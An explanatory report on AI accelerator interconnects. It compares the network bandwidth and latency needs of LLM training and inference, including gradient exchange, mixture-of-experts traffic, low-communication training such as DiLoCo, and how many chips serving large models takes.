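# Whether AI inference now needs the same chip-to-chip networks as training

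## How AI chips are linked, and what the question means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, run on specialised processors called accelerators. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a market NVIDIA dominates. Google designs its own chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU). A model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in layers. Training finds good values for the weights. The chips run text through the model, measure the error in its predictions, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat for weeks or months. Inference, also called serving, uses the finished weights to answer requests.

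Before large language models, inference usually ran on one chip, while training needed a supercomputer, according to Ma and Patterson (2026) in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. Models have since become too large for one chip. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Scale-Up Networking*. Even at four bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, and NVIDIA's current Rubin GPU has 0.288 terabytes of memory. Serving such a model takes several chips that communicate constantly.

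Equipment buyers and governments both have reason to care whether serving AI models now needs the same chip-to-chip network as training them. Some proposals would restrict the links between chips so that a data centre could serve models but not train them. Such a restriction works only if the two jobs need different links.

### What the chips do when a model answers

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Serving a request has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, much as in training, because those tokens already exist. Arithmetic speed is usually the limit in this phase. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, and it must finish each token before starting the next. Each step involves little arithmetic, but the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again, so memory bandwidth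 is the limit.

The chips also keep a KV cache, which stores intermediate results called keys and values for every token so far, to avoid computing them again. They read this cache at every decoding step, and it grows with the number of users and the combined length of prompt and answer. Reasoning models generate lengthy working before the final answer, which lengthens the decode phase and enlarges the cache. Operators decode many users' requests together in a batch so that the requests share each fetch of the model's weights. A bigger batch raises each chip's output, but each user receives tokens more slowly.

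The largest open models are now mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through all the weights of a layer. An MoE layer holds many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 256 experts per MoE layer and the router picks eight for each token. Memory has to hold all the experts, but the amount of computation depends mainly on the few in use. An MoE model can therefore fill the memory of many chips and still need no more computation per token than a much smaller dense model.

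### The levels of network

Data can pass between two chips over four levels of network. The bandwidths below are for NVIDIA's Blackwell generation and count one direction only. The delays are design targets and physical limits, not measurements.

| Level | Chips it joins | One-way bandwidth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside a node | Usually 8 | 900 GB/s per chip | Under 1 µs |
| Across a rack | 72 | 900 GB/s per chip | Under 1 µs |
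| Scale-out network | Thousands to over 100,000 | 50 to 100 GB/s per chip | Over 2 µs |
| Between sites | Whole data centres | Varies, far less per chip | 5 µs per km of fibre, plus switching |

A node is one server. *The Hot Chip is a Rack* (2025), a tutorial at the chip-design conference Hot Chips, defines it as everything under a single operating system. The delay targets for the first three levels come from the same tutorial. NVIDIA's fast link inside the node is NVLink. A Blackwell GPU has 18 NVLink connections, which together carry 900 GB/s in each direction (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *One-Sided Expert-Parallel All-to-All for Mixture-of-Experts Inference over NVLink*, 2026). Switches let all eight GPUs of a server reach one another.

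NVIDIA's product table lists 1,800 GB/s for the same hardware because it adds the two directions together. This is fair, since a chip can send 900 GB/s and receive 900 GB/s at the same time, but the totals are easy to confuse with one-way figures. The table lists the older Hopper generation at 900 GB/s, which matches Blackwell's one-way figure, but Hopper's one-way figure is 450 GB/s.

NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 NVL72 racks extend the links used within a server to 72 GPUs, so each GPU can reach more chips quickly, at the same bandwidth as before. The rack is a natural stopping place because plain copper cable, the cheapest and most reliable medium, reaches only about a metre at 200 gigabits per second, by the Hot Chips tutorial's estimate. Optical links reach further but cost more and usually use more power. Google uses them to join racks of TPUs into pods, which hold up to 9,216 chips in the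 case of Ironwood. Each chip in a pod connects directly only to its neighbours, so data for a distant chip makes several hops.

Engineers call the set of chips on the fastest shared links a scale-up domain, because that set can span a server, a rack or many racks. Xu and colleagues would define it by performance, as the number of chips over which the links can sustain the bandwidth and delay a given workload requires.

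Data leaves the domain through a network card and enters a scale-out network, which runs on Ethernet or InfiniBand. Li and colleagues give 800 gigabits per second (100 GB/s) per GPU for the card used with the newer Blackwell systems. When Microsoft announced a large cluster of GB300 racks, it described that rate as twice the GB200's, which puts the older rack at 50 GB/s per GPU. Bandwidth therefore falls by a factor of 9 to 18 at the edge of the domain. The drop is smaller for Rubin, Blackwell's successor, for which NVIDIA now lists 3 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth per GPU (it had earlier announced 3.6) and 0.45 TB/s of network bandwidth. By NVIDIA's usual convention, both figures add the two directions, so the one-way bandwidths are 1.5 and 0.225 TB/s, which differ by a factor of just under 7.

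The advantage of a scale-out network is how many chips it can link. Google's newest can link 134,000, according to *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026). But delay and bandwidth can vary considerably within such a network. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a cluster where delays between chips in different racks are 7 times those between the closest chips, rising to 15 times between zones and 30 times between buildings. The links between buildings can carry only about 36% of the traffic that the chips could send.

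Distance adds much more delay once a network leaves the site. NVIDIA's *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories* counts anything over 500 metres as "scale-across" networking and puts the travel time of light in fibre at 5 µs per kilometre, so 1,000 kilometres takes 5 milliseconds each way, before any switching delay. *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* (2026) gives a delay of tens of milliseconds between training sites, including switches and queues. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes one such connection, between AI data centres in Atlanta and Wisconsin.

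Links between data centres have no standard bandwidth. The test link in *GeoPipe* (2025) carried 3.2 terabits per second over 120 kilometres. That is 400 GB/s shared by all the machines at each end, less than half of what a single Blackwell GPU can send over NVLink. In *TensorHub* (2026), two data centres communicate through one 200-gigabit network card per machine, which gives each machine's GPUs 25 GB/s to share.

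### Dividing a model among chips

How much these differences matter depends on how the chips share the work. There are four common ways, and large systems combine them.

- Data parallelism copies the whole model and gives each copy, or replica, different text to process. In training, the replicas have to merge their corrections to the weights at every step; in serving, they can answer separate requests without communicating.
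- Tensor parallelism splits each layer, so that several chips compute parts of the same multiplication. They have to merge their partial results before the calculation can go on, and this happens repeatedly within every layer.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a different run of layers. Each passes its output to the next.
- Expert parallelism places the experts of an MoE layer on different chips. Every such layer then needs two exchanges among the chips: dispatch, which sends tokens to their experts, and combine, which returns the results.

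For systems of late 2026, the Hot Chips tutorial allots tensor parallelism 1.8 TB/s one way and less than 1 µs of delay. Pipeline parallelism gets 200 GB/s, and its delay may exceed 2 µs. Data parallelism in training can work with about 10 to 200 GB/s and tolerate delays of up to milliseconds. Engineers therefore try to keep tensor and expert parallelism inside the scale-up domain and let pipeline and data parallelism extend beyond it.

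### How long an exchange takes

Xu and colleagues approximate the time for one exchange as

$$T \approx r\,\alpha + \frac{D}{B}$$

where $r$ is the number of rounds that have to happen one after another, $\alpha$ is the fixed delay of each round (starting the operation, crossing switches, waiting for the other chips), $D$ is the number of bytes each chip sends, and $B$ is the one-way bandwidth it actually gets. In words: rounds times fixed delay, plus bytes divided by bandwidth.

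The running example is Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta with 126 layers, split across eight chips with tensor parallelism. During prefill of 8,192 tokens, each chip must send about 470 megabytes for every merge of partial results. That takes 0.5 milliseconds at 900 GB/s and 4.7 milliseconds at 100 GB/s. With two merges per layer, communication takes 0.13 seconds in total over the fast links and 1.2 seconds over the slow ones, if none of it overlaps with computation. A fixed delay of a few microseconds per merge adds very little to either total.

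When a model decodes for a single user, by contrast, the fixed delay of each merge matters more than the time spent sending data. One token amounts to 33 kilobytes, and each chip sends about 57 kilobytes per merge, which takes 0.06 µs on the fast links and 0.6 µs on the slow ones. If the model has to produce a token every 10 to 25 milliseconds and communication may use a tenth of that time, Xu and colleagues calculate that each of the 252 merges has 4 to 10 µs, and the fixed delay takes up nearly all of it. Li and colleagues measured the same pattern in MoE layers. With one token per GPU, dispatch and combine together took 17.4 µs on eight Blackwell GPUs using their quickest method, although sending the data alone would take less than 1 µs.

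Ma and Patterson conclude that delay matters more than bandwidth in decoding because the messages are small. That holds for small batches, but bandwidth matters a good deal for large ones, which operators run to make tokens cheaper. If the same eight chips decode tokens for 256 users together, each merge moves about 15 megabytes per chip, which takes 16 µs at 900 GB/s and 147 µs at 100 GB/s.

### Four meanings of interconnect demand

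"Interconnect demand" can refer to at least four quantities, including domain size (the number of chips that the fast links must connect), bandwidth per chip ($B$ in the formula), and tolerable delay ($r\alpha$). Training and serving may converge on some of these and still differ on others. For serving Llama 3.1 405B, Xu and colleagues derive a domain of 16 chips, a bandwidth of 235 to 470 GB/s per chip, and a tolerable delay of 4 to 10 µs per merge. The bandwidth figure comes from prefill and the delay figure from decode, so a system that runs both must meet both requirements, even though no single operation does.

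The remaining quantity is traffic between domains, which differs in kind between training and serving. Xu and colleagues give the example of sixteen chips that hold two copies of a model, eight chips to a copy. In serving, the copies work independently, and neither needs data from the other to produce its next token. In training, the copies have to merge their corrections at every step, so every step depends on the link between the two groups. Serving does send some data across domains, notably when prefill and decode run on different servers, but adding copies to handle more users does not by itself require them to communicate.

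"Need" is also ambiguous, because a slower network often makes a job slower or more expensive without making it impossible. Meta, for example, served Llama 3.1 405B on two eight-GPU Hopper servers, with tensor parallelism inside each server and a pipeline between them. NVLink linked at most eight GPUs in standard Hopper servers, so the two servers communicated over a slower network. An operator comparing prices and a regulator asking what a restricted data centre could still do may reasonably define "need" differently.

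### Two views

One view is that training and inference increasingly need the same networks. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) treats fast links among many chips as a primary requirement for inference, because frontier models far exceed the memory of any one device. NVIDIA calls scale-up networking "one of the most important architectural decisions in the AI factory", for inference as well as training, and says elsewhere that MoE models create all-to-all traffic in both. NVIDIA sells these links, so its claims alone are weak evidence, but its customers seem to agree. Microsoft reports that it and OpenAI use GB200 racks both to train and to deploy frontier models, and it describes its GB300 machines as optimised for reasoning models.

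On the other view, most serving still needs only one server, and serving that needs more has a different network problem from training. Memory per chip is growing along with models. Ma and Patterson want to speed up that growth with a new kind of flash memory that would hold ten times as much, partly so that a model would fit on fewer chips and less data would have to move. NVIDIA still offers eight-GPU servers in the Rubin generation, and one of its datasheets advertises such a server for Kimi K2 Thinking, from a model family with about a trillion parameters. In describing what Google's network has to provide, Siman-Tov and Singh associate training with enormous bandwidth and serving with strict control of delay.

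Part of this disagreement comes from the two sides measuring different things. A company that buys 72-GPU racks for serving has found that a large fast domain is worth the money, but this doesn't show that its racks need to exchange much data with one another. Likewise, the small messages sent during decoding don't determine how many chips the fast domain should contain. The two sides directly disagree about domain size, specifically whether models will keep outgrowing a server's memory, and how much speed a rack adds, or money it saves, when a server would be enough.

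## What training sends between chips

Engineers call each round of the training cycle a step, and each step has four parts. Training Llama 3.1 405B took roughly a million steps.

1. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of text through the model's layers and predict each next token.
2. In the backward pass, they work from the last layer to the first and calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The result is the gradient, a list with one number for every weight.
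3. In the gradient exchange, the copies of the model average their gradients, which differ because the copies processed different text.
4. In the update, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes) adjusts the weights, and all the copies begin the next step with identical weights.

Tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism produce much the same kind of traffic in training and serving, but training sends another round of it during the backward pass, while serving runs only the forward pass. Training also exchanges gradients between chips, which serving does not do.

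### The Llama 3.1 405B run

Meta published the layout of Llama 3.1 405B's training run in detail in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and several later estimates of training traffic start from it. The largest open models are now several times the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

Memory explains only a small part of the run's size. Xu and colleagues allow 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the gradients, a more precise copy of the weights and the optimiser's records. That comes to 6.5 terabytes, which fits on 102 H100s, the Hopper-generation GPUs that Meta used, but they would take about 30 years to finish the run. Training a dense model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens require 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Finishing in 60 days at 40% of the chips' peak speed would take 18,478 H100s, and Meta used up to 16,384.

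Meeting the deadline thus takes about 180 times as many chips as meeting the memory requirement, and most of the extra chips run further copies of the model. Meta split each layer across the eight GPUs of a server and divided the layers among 16 servers, so one copy occupied 128 GPUs. At 128 GPUs per copy, Xu and colleagues' estimate comes to 145 copies. Meta's largest configuration had 128 copies, and all of them had to arrive at the same new weights at every step.

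Meta followed the usual arrangement, running tensor parallelism inside each server and pipeline and data parallelism over an outer network, which was Ethernet with 50 GB/s per GPU. That network gave full bandwidth within blocks of 3,072 GPUs, but the links between blocks could carry only a seventh of what the GPUs could send. Meta put data parallelism outermost because the chips can fetch weights in advance and combine gradients while other calculations continue.

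The table below estimates how much data each form of parallelism sends, based on the published layout. Each copy of the model processes 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per 6.2-second step. The tensor figure assumes two merges per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The pipeline figure assumes that the eight GPUs of a server share each transfer.

| Parallelism | What moves | Where | Sent per GPU per step | Average rate per GPU |
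|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | Partial results, in every layer | Inside the server | About 240 GB | 38 GB/s |
| Pipeline | Activations and their gradients, between groups of layers | Between servers | At least 1 GB | 0.2 GB/s or more |
| Data | Gradients at 16 bits per weight | Across the cluster | About 6 GB | 1 GB/s |

Most of the bytes stay within the server. The GPUs have to wait for each tensor-parallel merge, so its speed matters more than the average rate suggests. The merges take about half a second of each step at Hopper's 450 GB/s, but would take 4.7 seconds at the outer network's 50 GB/s. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *RailX*, a design for a very large training network, that tensor-parallel traffic is hard to overlap with computation.

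Training on long texts enlarges the groups of chips that work together. For sequences of 131,072 tokens, Meta added context parallelism, which divides a single text among chips, so the 16,384 GPUs formed eight groups of 2,048 instead of 128 groups of 128. The GPUs' useful computing speed fell slightly, from 41% of their peak to 38%.

### How much gradient traffic leaves each copy

A widely used figure for gradient traffic, 131 GB/s, comes from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), where it serves as the starting point for a proposed bandwidth cap. The calculation needs the size of the gradient and the length of a step. At 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight, the gradient of a 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 GB. A step processed about 16.8 million tokens, or 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, and 16,384 GPUs performing 400 trillion operations per second each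 need 6.2 seconds for that. So

$$\frac{405 \times 10^{9} \times 2 \text{ bytes}}{6.2 \text{ s}} \approx 131 \text{ GB/s}.$$

Each copy has to send this much and receive the same amount. A copy has 128 GPUs, so each GPU's share is only about 1 GB/s, or 2% of what its network card could carry.

The real run sent more data than this calculation suggests. The calculation assumes that each copy sends its gradient once to a central server and receives the average once, but with the usual methods, there is no such server and each copy sends more data. Meta also combined gradients at 32 bits, which doubles the figure to about 260 GB/s, and its chips then had to redistribute the updated weights. If each transfer happened once per step and the weights were sent at 16 bits, the total was about 390 GB/s in each direction, or 3 GB/s per GPU.

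A larger model doesn't necessarily raise the rate, because its steps may take longer. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) puts the gradient of a 671-billion-parameter model at 1.34 terabytes and assumes a step of ten seconds. That works out to 134 GB/s each way, almost the same as for Llama.

The expensive networks of training clusters have more capacity than these averages require, partly because gradients arrive in bursts, and any part of the exchange that doesn't overlap with computation leaves the whole cluster idle. Another reason is that the margin shrinks as a cluster grows. If the batch stays the same size, more chips finish the computation sooner, but the gradient is as big as before. *RAPID-LLM* (2025) simulated Llama 3.1 405B training with 400 GB/s and 200 GB/s of network bandwidth per server. The slower network made no difference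 up to 2,048 GPUs, provided that the layout was the best available, but at 4,096 it made training 1.64 times slower.

### Training mixture-of-experts models

MoE models add dispatch and combine to this traffic, and the number of experts makes it hard to keep that traffic inside one server. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower NVLink. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a 16-stage pipeline with no tensor parallelism, in which each layer's experts are spread over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Xu and colleagues count 1,024 GPUs for one full set of experts, so the cluster had room for two sets.

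Most of the expert traffic therefore had to cross between servers, where DeepSeek had 50 GB/s per GPU, against 160 GB/s over NVLink. Left alone, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing. DeepSeek's engineers got around this in several ways:

- The router could send a token to experts on at most four servers.
- Each token crossed the slow network once per server, and NVLink then passed it on to the right GPUs.
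- Dispatch used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.
- A new pipeline schedule, DualPipe, ran the communication for one batch of tokens while the chips computed another.

DeepSeek reports that almost none of the expert traffic then delayed the computation, but the method used 20 of each GPU's processing units for communication instead of arithmetic. Training suits this kind of overlap because nobody is waiting for any particular token, so the chips can work on another part of the batch while data is in transit.

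Rack-scale links make much of this effort unnecessary. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), about NVIDIA's training software, compares layouts for a 61-layer MoE model on H100 servers and GB200 racks. In a rack, all 64 GPUs of an expert group share NVLink. The racks' larger memory also allows four pipeline stages instead of eight, with no tensor parallelism. The CPUs that issue instructions to the GPUs then replace communication as the main bottleneck.

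Small domains still work if each layer's experts fit inside one. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (2026) describes training a 220-billion-parameter MoE model on 3,072 GPU tiles (separately addressable halves of a GPU) of the Aurora supercomputer, which has 12 tiles per server. Each layer's experts stayed inside one server, and an eight-stage pipeline ran between servers. The run covered only 100 billion tokens because its purpose was to test this layout.

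Some engineers want domains far larger than a rack for training. Bernadskiy, Carson and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics*, cite a study in which expert communication took up 47% of the forward pass even at 900 GB/s per GPU. They calculate that optical links joining several racks would train a model of over a trillion parameters 2.7 times faster. That figure comes from a model of the hardware, not a measurement, and their company, Lightmatter, sells such links. Still, it is consistent with the DeepSeek and NVIDIA accounts, in which MoE training gains from a larger scale-up domain for the same basic reason that MoE serving might. Having 72-GPU racks in a data centre is therefore poor evidence of whether it is used for training or inference. Gradient exchange between domains is better evidence, as long as training continues to need it at every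 step.

### Synchronising less often

Developers have practical reasons to reduce that exchange. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that clusters of more than 100,000 accelerators are outgrowing single data centres, which lack the power and cooling for them. Links between sites are slow. Synchronising at every step also makes training fragile. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, and the failure of a single GPU could force the whole job to restart.

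DiLoCo (short for distributed low-communication training) lets each group of chips, called a learner, train alone for many steps. Every $H$ steps the learners compare their weights. If they all started from weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$ and learner $m$ has arrived at $\theta_m$, the average change over $M$ learners is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\theta_{\text{old}} - \theta_m\right).$$

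A second optimiser treats $\Delta$ as a gradient and updates the shared weights, and the learners continue from the updated weights. It keeps some momentum from earlier rounds, which works much better than averaging the weights. Synchronising every 100 steps would cut Llama's 131 GB/s to an average of 1.3 GB/s.

In the first experiments, on tiny models with 150 million parameters, DiLoCo with 500 steps between exchanges performed about as well as ordinary data-parallel training. In a follow-up with 1.1 billion parameters, it did slightly worse than ordinary training with 125 steps between exchanges, and worse still with 500.

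The original DiLoCo sends all the weights at once, so the network sits idle most of the time and then carries as large a burst as before. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues, using only 4 bits per value. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google introduced in April 2026, also lets learners run at different speeds. A central program on ordinary processors collects fragments from whichever learners are ready, combines them so that learners that have processed more text count for more, and returns the result.

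Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) compared Decoupled DiLoCo with ordinary data-parallel training in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They trained 5-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, using eight learners, and estimate that Decoupled DiLoCo needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. It averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, against 70.1 and 58.7 for the ordinary method. After identical fine-tuning, the DiLoCo model scored lower on a knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4) and higher on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8). The two methods also had similar results for dense models up to 9 billion parameters and for MoE models that use up to 3.8 billion per token.

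The same team simulated a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. The cluster did useful work 58% of the time with ordinary training, even with software that works around failed chips, and 88% of the time with Decoupled DiLoCo. Outside simulation, Google DeepMind (2026) used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. That is at most about 0.6 GB/s, well below what one GPU's network card can carry.

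Other researchers have found a clearer loss of quality. In *AutoLoCo* (2026), a model that synchronised at every step reached a validation loss (its prediction error on unseen text) of 2.723. DiLoCo, with 100 synchronisations in the whole run, reached 2.802. The paper's own variant, which adjusts the interval between synchronisations during training, reached 2.784 with 73. Closing even such small gaps can take a lot of extra computing.

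The number of learners seems to matter a lot. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports tests with up to 128 learners on a model of 178 million parameters. Every low-communication method, including the paper's own improved version, fell further behind ordinary training as learners were added. Google's comparisons used eight learners. If an operator divided 16,384 GPUs among eight learners, each would have 2,048 GPUs and, in Llama's layout, 16 copies of the model that still exchanged gradients at every step. So the good results mostly concern slow links between large clusters, and they provide much less evidence about training on many small groups of chips with slow connections between them, which would require far more learners. Larger models may tolerate more learners, since Douillard and colleagues find that their method improves relative to ordinary training as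 models grow, but none of these studies tested it near the scale of DeepSeek-V3.

Compression could reduce the traffic further. One earlier method shrank gradients 117-fold without hurting fine-tuning results. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated DiLoCo over 1,000 kilometres of fibre and found that a toy network with 22,000 parameters needed 5 bits per value and could miss 2% of the exchanges. A language model with 70 million parameters tolerated 1 bit per value early in training, but Reddy didn't train it long enough to find out how many bits it would need later. For the toy network, 1 bit was not enough once it had converged.

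The savings also appear on real hardware. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained Llama 3.1 8B on two servers, first with ordinary synchronisation and then with DiLoCo at 500 steps between exchanges. Total traffic between the servers fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. Infrequent exchanges can still cause delays. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes the periodic exchange as bandwidth-heavy and vulnerable to slow or failed machines, and proposes an approximate exchange that can partly overlap with computation.

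### Reinforcement learning and fresh weights

After the initial training on text, developers now train models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores its answers, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers, called rollout, is ordinary inference. The 2026 *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* says that the company behind the Laguna models uses the same software to generate rollouts and to answer its customers' requests.

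Rollout took 49% of the time in an average step over the first 60 steps of training Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, according to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). The prompt and answer lengths came from real Azure traffic. When the researchers lengthened the answers to imitate extended reasoning, rollout's share rose to 58%. The system ran each phase separately, and the shares would differ for other tasks and models.

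Developers can run training and generation in turn on the same chips, or give each its own pool. If they share chips, generation runs on chips with a training network whether or not it needs one. Separate pools can have different layouts. As *WeightBridge* (2026) explains, trainers can use longer pipelines and spread experts over more chips because large batches make up for the overhead, whereas generating engines are usually set up for quick decoding and independent replicas. Separate pools also add a new kind of traffic, because the training chips must send updated weights to the generating chips.

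Researchers disagree about how much this transfer matters. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) calls it a central bottleneck as systems grow. *What Broke & Why* (2026) dismisses the concern, reporting that sending 27 GB of weights over NVLink took 0.019 seconds, less than 0.2% of a step. Over a 30 GB/s connection, it would take about one second, compared with 11 seconds for generation. Model size and link speed could explain the disagreement, since sending hundreds of gigabytes over a slow connection would take minutes.

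Software can take more time than the network. In *FlashNext-RL* (2026), the trainer sent about 260 GB of weights to six generating engines after every step. At the measured network speed of 390 GB/s, sending them would take 0.7 seconds per receiving server. The full update took 15 to 18 seconds, mostly because the system had to gather the weights from the trainer's chips, rearrange them for the engines and load them. Generation stopped during the update. Some systems let it continue during the transfer, but the answers then come from slightly outdated weights.

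If each replica of a 671-billion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, receives new weights every five minutes, it needs 671 GB every 300 seconds, or about 2.2 GB/s. That is about a sixtieth of the 134 GB/s of gradients estimated above for a model of this size, and it flows in only one direction. But it is over a thousand times the traffic of prompts and answers, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin put at about 1.4 MB/s for a replica on 72 GPUs.

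Much of the 2.2 GB/s may be avoidable. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the weights slightly, and most changes disappear when the system rounds them to the 16-bit format that the generators use. Sending only the values that differ after rounding gives the generators exactly the same model. *SparseRL-Sync* reports that this makes each transfer 32 to 54 times smaller, and up to about 100 times with lossless compression. A hundredfold reduction would bring the example down to 22 MB/s, but the five minutes may cover several steps, which would change more weights and make the reduction smaller.

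The trainers still have to exchange gradients. For a 32-billion-parameter model, a full set of gradients at 32 bits takes up 128 GB, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), and four trainers together send hundreds of gigabytes in each round. Reinforcement learning therefore splits a training job into a part that needs this exchange and a part, often about as large, that generates outputs and needs only a serving network and regular deliveries of weights. The second part could run in a data centre with no fast link to the trainers, as long as the weights arrive often enough.

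## How many linked chips it takes to serve one model

A chip that only generates answers exchanges no gradients, but if it holds just part of a model, it depends on the chips that hold the rest. Memory determines how small that group can be. In the bound that Xu and colleagues use, the number of chips is at least

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{W + K}{\eta M} \right\rceil,$$

where $W$ is the size of the weights, $K$ is the size of the KV cache and working memory, $M$ is the memory of one chip, and $\eta$ is the fraction of it that the model can use. The brackets mean rounding up. Serving software usually sets $\eta$ between 0.8 and 0.9, because it needs some memory for itself and can't fill the rest without gaps.

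A first estimate can leave out $K$ and assume four bits, or half a byte, per weight. NVIDIA's B200, a Blackwell GPU, has 180 GB of memory, and 80% of that is 144 GB. A trillion parameters take up 500 GB, and 500/144 rounds up to 4 chips. The table repeats the calculation for larger models and for chips with 288 GB, such as NVIDIA's B300 and AMD's MI355X. The last two columns use the size of the files that operators load.

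| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | B200s | 288 GB chips | Actual size | B200s at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 500 GB | 4 | 3 | 555 GB | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 6 | 4 | 893 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 10 | 7 | 1,560 GB | 11 |

The actual files are larger because only part of each model uses four bits. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the experts use four bits and the rest uses eight, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a deployment guide for the open-source serving program vLLM. The official release also includes a small extra module of about 28 GB that speeds up decoding. In Kimi K3, the attention layers and several other parts don't use the four-bit format, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. That format, MXFP4, also stores an 8-bit scaling factor for every 32 weights, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight.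 The cloud company Lambda puts Kimi K3's total size at about 1.56 terabytes. Four bits is still a realistic assumption for most of the weights, since both developers trained their models to work at that precision.

### From the bound to real deployments

Operators mostly serve a model on 4, 8 or 16 linked chips. Servers come with eight GPUs each, or four each in NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, and tensor parallelism works best when a layer can be split equally among the chips. Kimi K3, for example, has 96 attention heads per layer, which divide evenly among 8 or 16 chips but not among 7, 10 or 11.

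DeepSeek-V4-Pro runs on eight chips. NVIDIA's *deepseek v4 pro 0813* describes one layout with eight H200s (Hopper GPUs with 141 GB each) in a single server, and another with eight Blackwell GPUs in two four-GPU servers in the same rack, joined by NVLink. If 80% of their memory is usable, eight H200s hold 902 GB, only 9 GB more than the weights, and vLLM limits the context on the H200s to 800,000 tokens instead of a million to leave room for the cache.

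Kimi K3 can "barely fit" in one server with eight B300s and needs at least 16 B200s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). The weights alone exceed the 1,440 GB of memory on eight B200s. A user's report on Hugging Face, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, describes a working deployment on two ordinary H200 servers, whose NVLink connections don't extend between servers. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* announcement nevertheless recommends 64 or more accelerators, eight times the B300 minimum, because inference is more efficient on a larger group of chips joined by fast links. The main reason is how the experts are spread across the chips, which the next section covers, rather than the amount of memory the model needs.

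Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, has done as much as larger memories to keep down the number of chips needed. vLLM's *DeepSeek V3* lists eight H200s for that model's 8-bit weights and four B200s for a 4-bit version. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024 with 16-bit weights, takes up 810 GB and needs at least 13 H100s by the same bound. The newer Kimi K3 has seven times as many parameters but takes up less than twice as many bytes, and it needs seven B300s.

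Neither trend is certain to continue. NVIDIA's newest GPU, Rubin, has the same 288 GB of memory as the B300, and developers who have already gone from 16 bits per weight to 4 have little room to cut further. If models stay at four bits and chips stay at 288 GB, the next doubling in model size will make the weights alone too large for one eight-GPU server.

### Room for users

The weights take up a fixed amount of memory, but the KV cache grows with every user and every token. For each token, Llama 3.1 405B stores eight keys and eight values per layer, each made of 128 two-byte numbers. Over 126 layers, that comes to 516 kilobytes, so one conversation of 131,072 tokens needs 68 GB, most of an H100's memory. If 90% of their memory is usable, Meta's sixteen H100s have about 340 GB left after the weights, enough for five such conversations or about 80 with 8,192 tokens each.

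As *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) explains, users in a batch share the weights but each needs a separate cache, so a large cache forces smaller batches, which also leave the chips' arithmetic units underused. In GPT-3, a 2020 model, the cache for one request of 2,048 tokens took 9 GB. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, compresses keys and values into one short vector and needs 1/67 as much cache per token as GPT-3.

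*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) shrinks the cache further. At a million tokens, V4-Pro's cache is a tenth the size of its predecessor's and about 2% of what a common attention design would need. With V4-Pro's 61 layers, that common design would need about 250 GB, against 5 GB for V4-Pro. Long contexts alone are therefore a much weaker reason for large groups of chips than they were with Llama.

The way a model is divided among chips also matters. In Kimi K3, 69 of the 93 layers keep a fixed-size summary of the text so far, and only the other 24 store something for every token. The compressed cache for those 24 layers takes up about 27 kilobytes per token on each GPU, according to the documentation of SGLang, another serving program. With ordinary tensor parallelism, every GPU keeps a full copy of this cache, so adding chips doesn't reduce how much each one has to store.

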